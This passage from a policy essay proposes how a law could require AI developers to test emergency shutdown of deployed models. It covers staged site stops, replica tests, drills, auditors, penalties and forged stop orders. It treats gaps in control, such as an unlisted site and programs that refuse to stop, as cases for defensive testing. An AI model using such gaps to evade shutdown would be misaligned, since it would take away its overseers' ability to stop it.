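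**Component tests** are those in the last column of the inventory table, plus tests of each alarm. The developer can run many of them automatically every night and after every update. The developer should trigger the shutdown separately from each place where it can be ordered, because one working trigger can hide a broken one. Narrower stops need their own tests. These stops include limits on a model's speed, computing power or users, which the government could order under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

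**Staged stop.** The developer moves customers' work away from one site, then stops the model there with the real emergency command. With 40 equal sites, each of the others takes on about 2.6% more work, which they can easily absorb at a quiet hour. The site should stay off for a day so that the tester can look for false restarts. At one site a week, each site is tested only once every 40 weeks. The rotation should include sites run by cloud partners.

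This is the first step that puts real customers at risk. The developer should confirm beforehand that the other sites have capacity for the extra work and that critical customers' fallbacks respond. If the transfer fails, staff should end the test, restore the site, and record the test as incomplete.

**End-to-end stop on a replica.** The replica is a small copy of the whole service, with the same shutdown program and its own credentials. The test starts with a simulated alarm and ends when outside measurements confirm that everything has stopped. If the replica uses 400 chips for four hours at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the computing costs $4,800, which is probably less than the cost of the engineers' time.

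Tests on a replica can miss problems that appear only at full scale, as the tests of single rods did at Browns Ferry. To reveal them, the developer can add thousands of small placeholder programs that receive and confirm the shutdown command without running a model. Some of these programs should ignore requests to stop.

The replica will still differ from the live service in ways that nobody has noticed. A law could therefore also require the developer to stop every copy of a real model on two occasions when it would lose almost no business. The first is just before launch, when the model is running on its final servers but has no customers. The second is when the developer retires an old model and has to stop every copy anyway. It could give customers a retirement date, wait until they have moved to a newer model, and then use the emergency command.

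**Unannounced drill.** The staff on duty receive an invented alarm and must decide what to do, as in the drill for trading firms. Their command should go to the replica by default, but they should not be able to tell from their screens whether it will reach the replica or the live service. After several successful drills, the developer could let the drill stop one live site that has already handed over its work. A few people outside the team on duty must know about the drill, including someone who can call it off and a witness. The next section discusses the witness's independence.

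Drills should begin with different kinds of alarm, such as an automatic alert or a worried email from a junior researcher. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when staff do not respond, and a drill in which nobody answers the alarm would show whether such a mechanism works.

If staff spend the time before deciding whether to shut the model down asking it to explain its behaviour, the examiner should record that as a fault. Their decision then depends on the model's cooperation, even if the stop command works without it.

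## Deciding who checks the evidence and what a failed test triggers

In the last section's example, a forgotten site kept running and appeared only on an electricity bill, not in the shutdown program's log. A law on shutdown tests therefore has to settle who checks the results and what happens to the service if the checker finds a site still running.

### Four possible checkers

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
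|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with an executive's signature | Complete | None | High | Low |
| An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Weakened by the hope of further work | High at the best firms | An auditor's fee |
| An auditor the state assigns | Whatever the law guarantees | Good, if the developer can't influence the next assignment | Depends on who is on the state's list | The same fee, plus the cost of running the scheme |
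| The regulator as witness | Whatever the law guarantees | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Probably low at first | Public salaries |

The developer's own engineers know the system best and can test it every night. But they would have to report the missing site, which they themselves forgot to add to the list. An executive's signature does not solve this, because an executive can sign a false statement believing it is true, as Knight Capital's did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CBS News that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

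A hired auditor is formally independent but wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, CalMatters reports. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

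An auditor under soft pressure would be more likely to accept the developer's list of sites without checking it, or agree to describe the slow site as a measurement problem, than to certify a shutdown that had plainly failed.

Auditors can also depend on developers for equipment. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model came from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A shutdown test needs much less of this help because it mostly measures machines. If three people spend five days on it at an assumed $2,000 a day each, the work costs $30,000, which any company that trains frontier models can afford.

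If the state assigns auditors, an auditor won't lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state consider doing this. Siegel-Singh proposes a related change, endorsed by Anthropic, in which companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than where the money comes from, because a developer that makes the choice can pick a lenient auditor even if the pool pays. It has little influence over an auditor it didn't choose, even if it pays that auditor a fixed fee itself.

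When the state assigns auditors, they have less reason to do good work because they get audits regardless of quality. The state could have a second auditor repeat a few audits each year and compare the results. It could also assign auditors for two or three years at a time, so they don't spend most of each audit learning a new system.

Few people are qualified to check the evidence, and they move between AI companies, government and outside research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on checking AI companies' claims, has thirteen authors, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services. One of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves don't suggest wrongdoing, but they show how hard it would be to find auditors with no ties to the companies.

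A regulator has no contract to lose, but it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and watching tests costs more than keeping records. California officials estimated that a July 2025 version of the state's auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That programme would have enrolled auditors and taken complaints about them, but would not have sent anyone to watch tests.

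Splitting the work among the developer, an auditor and the regulator seems best. The developer runs the frequent tests and keeps the logs. An assigned auditor watches the drills and compiles a separate inventory, using bills sent directly by the power and cloud companies. The regulator receives all the results and attends a few tests without saying in advance which ones.

The auditor needs to see lists of running programs, permission records and bills, but not the model's weights, so the access creates little risk of theft. It also needs to talk to staff. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, an engineer who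 reads this may hesitate to tell an auditor about a forgotten site. A shutdown law should state that staff may answer the auditor's questions.

### What California has settled about auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry and, from January 2029, bars anyone not listed from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. Newsom then ordered state officials to publish the criteria for designation by May 2027 and to open the registry by December 2027, about a year earlier than the laws require, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

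Several of the rules would suit a shutdown test. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or use anyone who was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months. Their reports must list faults, remedies and the limits of the audit, and they must keep the reports for ten years. According to the text of SB 813 in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation may charge the developer a market rate, but its fee may not depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from buying a good result outright, but not the soft pressure that Saurous described.

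The laws leave three gaps for anyone drafting a shutdown duty:

- SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit. It gives developers a mild incentive, because a court may consider an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).
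- A covered audit is one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law". California does not require a shutdown, so an auditor who tests one may fall outside the registry and its independence rules, unless the developer has promised the test in its SB 53 framework. A new bill should state that shutdown tests are covered.
- An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final version bars them only while they are taking part in it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could sign a report on Friday and apply for a job on Monday. A one-year ban for the person who signs would be reasonable, though a ban on everyone involved might leave too few auditors.

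The November report recommends requiring these organisations to hold licences and revoking the licences of any that lack independence or expertise. UA.News reports that the auditors would need enough access to the models to do their work. The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make each additional audit more expensive, whereas a flat charge on developers could raise the same money without discouraging audits.

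Some critics think it is too early to regulate auditors. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. Researchers share part of this concern. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test conditions. Ziosi says lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait.

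Most of this criticism concerns tests of how a model will behave. A shutdown test mostly measures whether programs on known machines have stopped and how long that took, and engineers know how to measure both. The criticism still applies to detection, because nobody has a settled way to test whether monitors would notice an agent misbehaving in a new way. A law could set pass limits for shutdown now and, until detection tests improve, require only that developers run them and record the results.

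### From a record to a full stop

Once a test has failed, the law can require one or more of five responses.

| Response | What it achieves | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Record the failure | Keeps the evidence for the next auditor | A minor fault, such as an outdated phone number |
| Report it within a deadline | Lets the regulator act and warn others | A fault that other developers may share |
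| Retest | Shows whether the repair worked | Never alone, because the service runs unprotected until the retest |
| Restrict the system until repaired | Reduces the harm a real emergency could do | A fault in part of the system, such as one site or one group of agents |
| Stop the system | Removes the danger | A fault that leaves no fast way to stop it |

The response to a failed test should depend on how much protection remains, as it does in a reactor licence. If one of three ways to send the stop command has failed, it is reasonable to give the developer a day to repair it. If one site fails to shut down on command, the developer can close that site and keep the others open. Other restrictions include accepting no new customers and withdrawing AI agents' credentials for outside systems.

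If a developer is ordered to close a service because its emergency shutdown is broken, it can usually still do so slowly, by moving customers away and switching off one site after another. A law should allow a few days for this so that customers have time to switch providers.

Restrictions are also a better incentive than fines of the present size. California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a one-day closure would cost it more than the maximum penalty for a violation.

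If retests are allowed, a developer could repeat the test until the shutdown passed. A shutdown that fails half the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Requiring three passes in a row would reduce that chance to 13%, but a shutdown that fails one time in five would still meet the requirement about half the time. The developer should therefore also have to explain what caused the failure and repeat the test under the conditions that produced it.

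Publishing test results could help attackers by showing them which developer takes longest to stop its agents. Under SB 813, auditors may remove details from their annual reports for reasons such as cybersecurity, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Siegel-Singh favours sharing results so that other evaluators can judge the work.

A law can mostly satisfy both concerns by sending everything to the regulator and publishing only the four measurements from the last section and any overdue tests. It should delay publication of a failure until the developer has repaired it, for perhaps ninety days at most. The objection still applies to faults that take longer to repair, and to the regulator's own files, which attackers would want to steal.

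### When an untested shutdown counts as a broken one

A failed test triggers all these responses, so a developer could avoid them by not testing. An AI law could borrow the reactor rule on overdue tests by giving every test result an expiry date. If the date passed without a new result, the developer would have to act as if the test had failed. The regulator would only need to show that the date had passed, not that anything was broken.

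The rule would work best when something new goes into service. Suppose the developer with 40 sites signs up a cloud partner and wants to open a forty-first. Nobody has ever stopped the model there, so the site counts as broken and may not serve customers until it passes a shutdown test. The developer loses a few days of extra capacity, and the people who want the site open have a reason to run the test soon. The rule would also have made it illegal to open the forgotten fortieth site without a test.

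The rule would be too severe in some other situations:

- If each weekly update cancelled every earlier result, the shutdown would almost always count as broken. Only changes that could affect the shutdown should do so.
- An urgent security repair should not have to wait for a test. The developer could install it at once and test within 24 hours.
- A developer should not have to close because the state's auditor was ill. If the developer was ready on the agreed date, the old result should remain valid for a few more days.
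- On the day the law takes effect, every shutdown is untested. The state would need to phase in the deadlines to avoid closing the whole industry.

The hardest case is a service that hospitals or power companies use and cannot replace quickly. Closing it over a late test could do more harm than the missing test. Officials and the developer would both know this, so neither would believe a threat to close it. A milder consequence that the regulator would actually impose would work better. For example, the regulator could ban the developer from releasing new models until the test is done, while the service continues under closer watch.

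### An evidence file for forty sites

The following file illustrates the last section's invented deployment. It splits the fifteen-minute limit into seven minutes for the decision and eight for the stop. The state has assigned the auditor, and all the numbers are examples. An overdue test has the same consequence as a failed one.

| Claim | Evidence | Interval | Retest after | Witness | If it fails |
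|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists every copy | Comparison with power and cloud bills | Monthly | New site or cloud partner | Auditor, once a year | Stop the unlisted copy and report it within 48 hours |
| Every alarm reaches the staff on duty | Simulated alarms from each source, including an outsider's email | Weekly | New model or major software change | Developer | Repair within 24 hours; someone watches the monitors meanwhile |
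| Staff order a stop within 7 minutes | Unannounced drill on the replica | 3 months | New model or new duty team | Auditor | New drill within 14 days; until then, severe alarms stop the service automatically |
| The command stops programs at all 40 sites within 8 minutes | Simultaneous stop of placeholder programs | Nightly | Major software change | Developer; auditor reads the logs | Close the failed site until it passes |
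| The model stops at each site and stays off for a day | Staged stop of a live site | One site a week | New site or cloud partner | Auditor, at four sites a year | Keep the site closed until it passes |
| The whole path works on a program that refuses to stop | End-to-end test on the replica | 3 months | New model or major software change | Auditor; the regulator may attend | No new models or customers; pass within 72 hours or begin an orderly closure |
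| Cloud partners can stop their copies | Partner stops a test copy at night | 6 months | New cloud partner | Auditor | Move customers away from the partner within 72 hours |
| Forged orders have no effect | Auditor sends a false order to stop and another to restart | 6 months | Major software change | Auditor | Repair within 24 hours; staff confirm every order by phone meanwhile |
| Critical customers can manage without the model | Each uses its fallback for an hour | Yearly | New critical customer | The customer | Exclude the customer from staged stops and set a date for a working fallback |

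The developer attaches its list of the copies it cannot recall. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) discusses how lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when. A developer must answer these questions for its own emergencies to complete the file.

Under this file, the failures in the last section would have had limited consequences. The developer would have to close the unlisted site and report it. The site that took eleven minutes would close until engineers had shortened the wait between commands and it had passed the test. The other 38 sites would each take on about 5% more work, and customers would probably not notice.

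The retest triggers need a definition of "major software change", because the developer has an incentive to call every change minor. A change should count as major if it affects the alarms, the shutdown program, the permissions or the way the model's programs start. The developer could keep a list of all changes, each labeled major or minor, and every year the auditor could pick twenty labeled minor and check whether the label was correct.

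Live tests should disrupt users little, though developers may object to the disruption. Only the weekly staged stop deliberately affects the live service, and only after customers' work has moved elsewhere. If one transfer in fifty went wrong, there would be about one failure a year. If each failure cut off the site's customers, a fortieth of the total, for ten minutes, the average loss would be about 16 seconds per customer per year.

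The average disruption doesn't reflect the effect on a hospital that is cut off, so the objection still holds for critical customers without a fallback. The file therefore excludes them from staged stops, but this leaves their sites untested until the fallback works. For all other customers, the disruption is too small to justify leaving the live shutdown untested.

### A switch that attackers want

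TJ Marlin runs Guardrail Technologies, which sells security software for AI. He supports a kill-switch law in principle but warns that "the switch becomes a target", according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Someone could steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. He also asks what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical.

Any developer has administrators who can switch off its service, so an intruder who takes over their accounts can already do the same. A legal duty to test shutdown gives the developer a regular occasion to check whether a forged order works, which is why the file includes a forged-order test.

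But a shutdown law can also give attackers new ways to force a shutdown. In the invented deployment, cloud partners can stop their own copies, and a government may also have the power to order a stop. Each needs a way to prove that an order is real, and each could be deceived. Stricter checks would help but would also slow a real stop. It seems sensible to let one person stop a single site, to require stronger proof of identity for stopping all forty sites, and to count the extra time toward the fifteen minutes.

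This objection still holds, because no login system is perfect and a false stop could hurt people who depend on the service. But it is mainly a reason to have fallbacks and a rehearsed restart. Without an emergency switch, the administrator accounts would still be vulnerable, and the developer would have no fast way to stop an intruder who was using its agents.

### A minimum that becomes the target

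Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects companies to do only what the government requires instead of competing on safety. The result, he says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, would be "a sort of false baseline of safety". Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law.

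The objection is stronger against a duty to have a shutdown capability, which a company can meet with a switch it has never tried, than against a duty to test and publish. Companies can compete on safety only if customers can compare them, and few developers now publish shutdown results. If all of them had to publish the time from alarm to last stop, a hospital choosing between two models could take it into account.

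Lawmakers can also reward developers that exceed the legal minimum. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created "advanced safety standards" above that minimum, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law omits them. A shutdown law could revive the idea by letting a developer that repeatedly stops everything in half the permitted time run some tests less often.

Thierer is probably still right that most companies would aim for the limit. A developer that has to stop within fifteen minutes is unlikely to spend much on getting that down to five, and its engineers will prepare for the tests they expect. The auditor can counter this preparation by changing the alarm, the hour and the load without notice. Because companies will treat the limit as the goal, it has to be based on how fast the danger can grow. Even so, a developer that only just met a fifteen-minute limit would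 be much faster than OpenAI was in July 2026.
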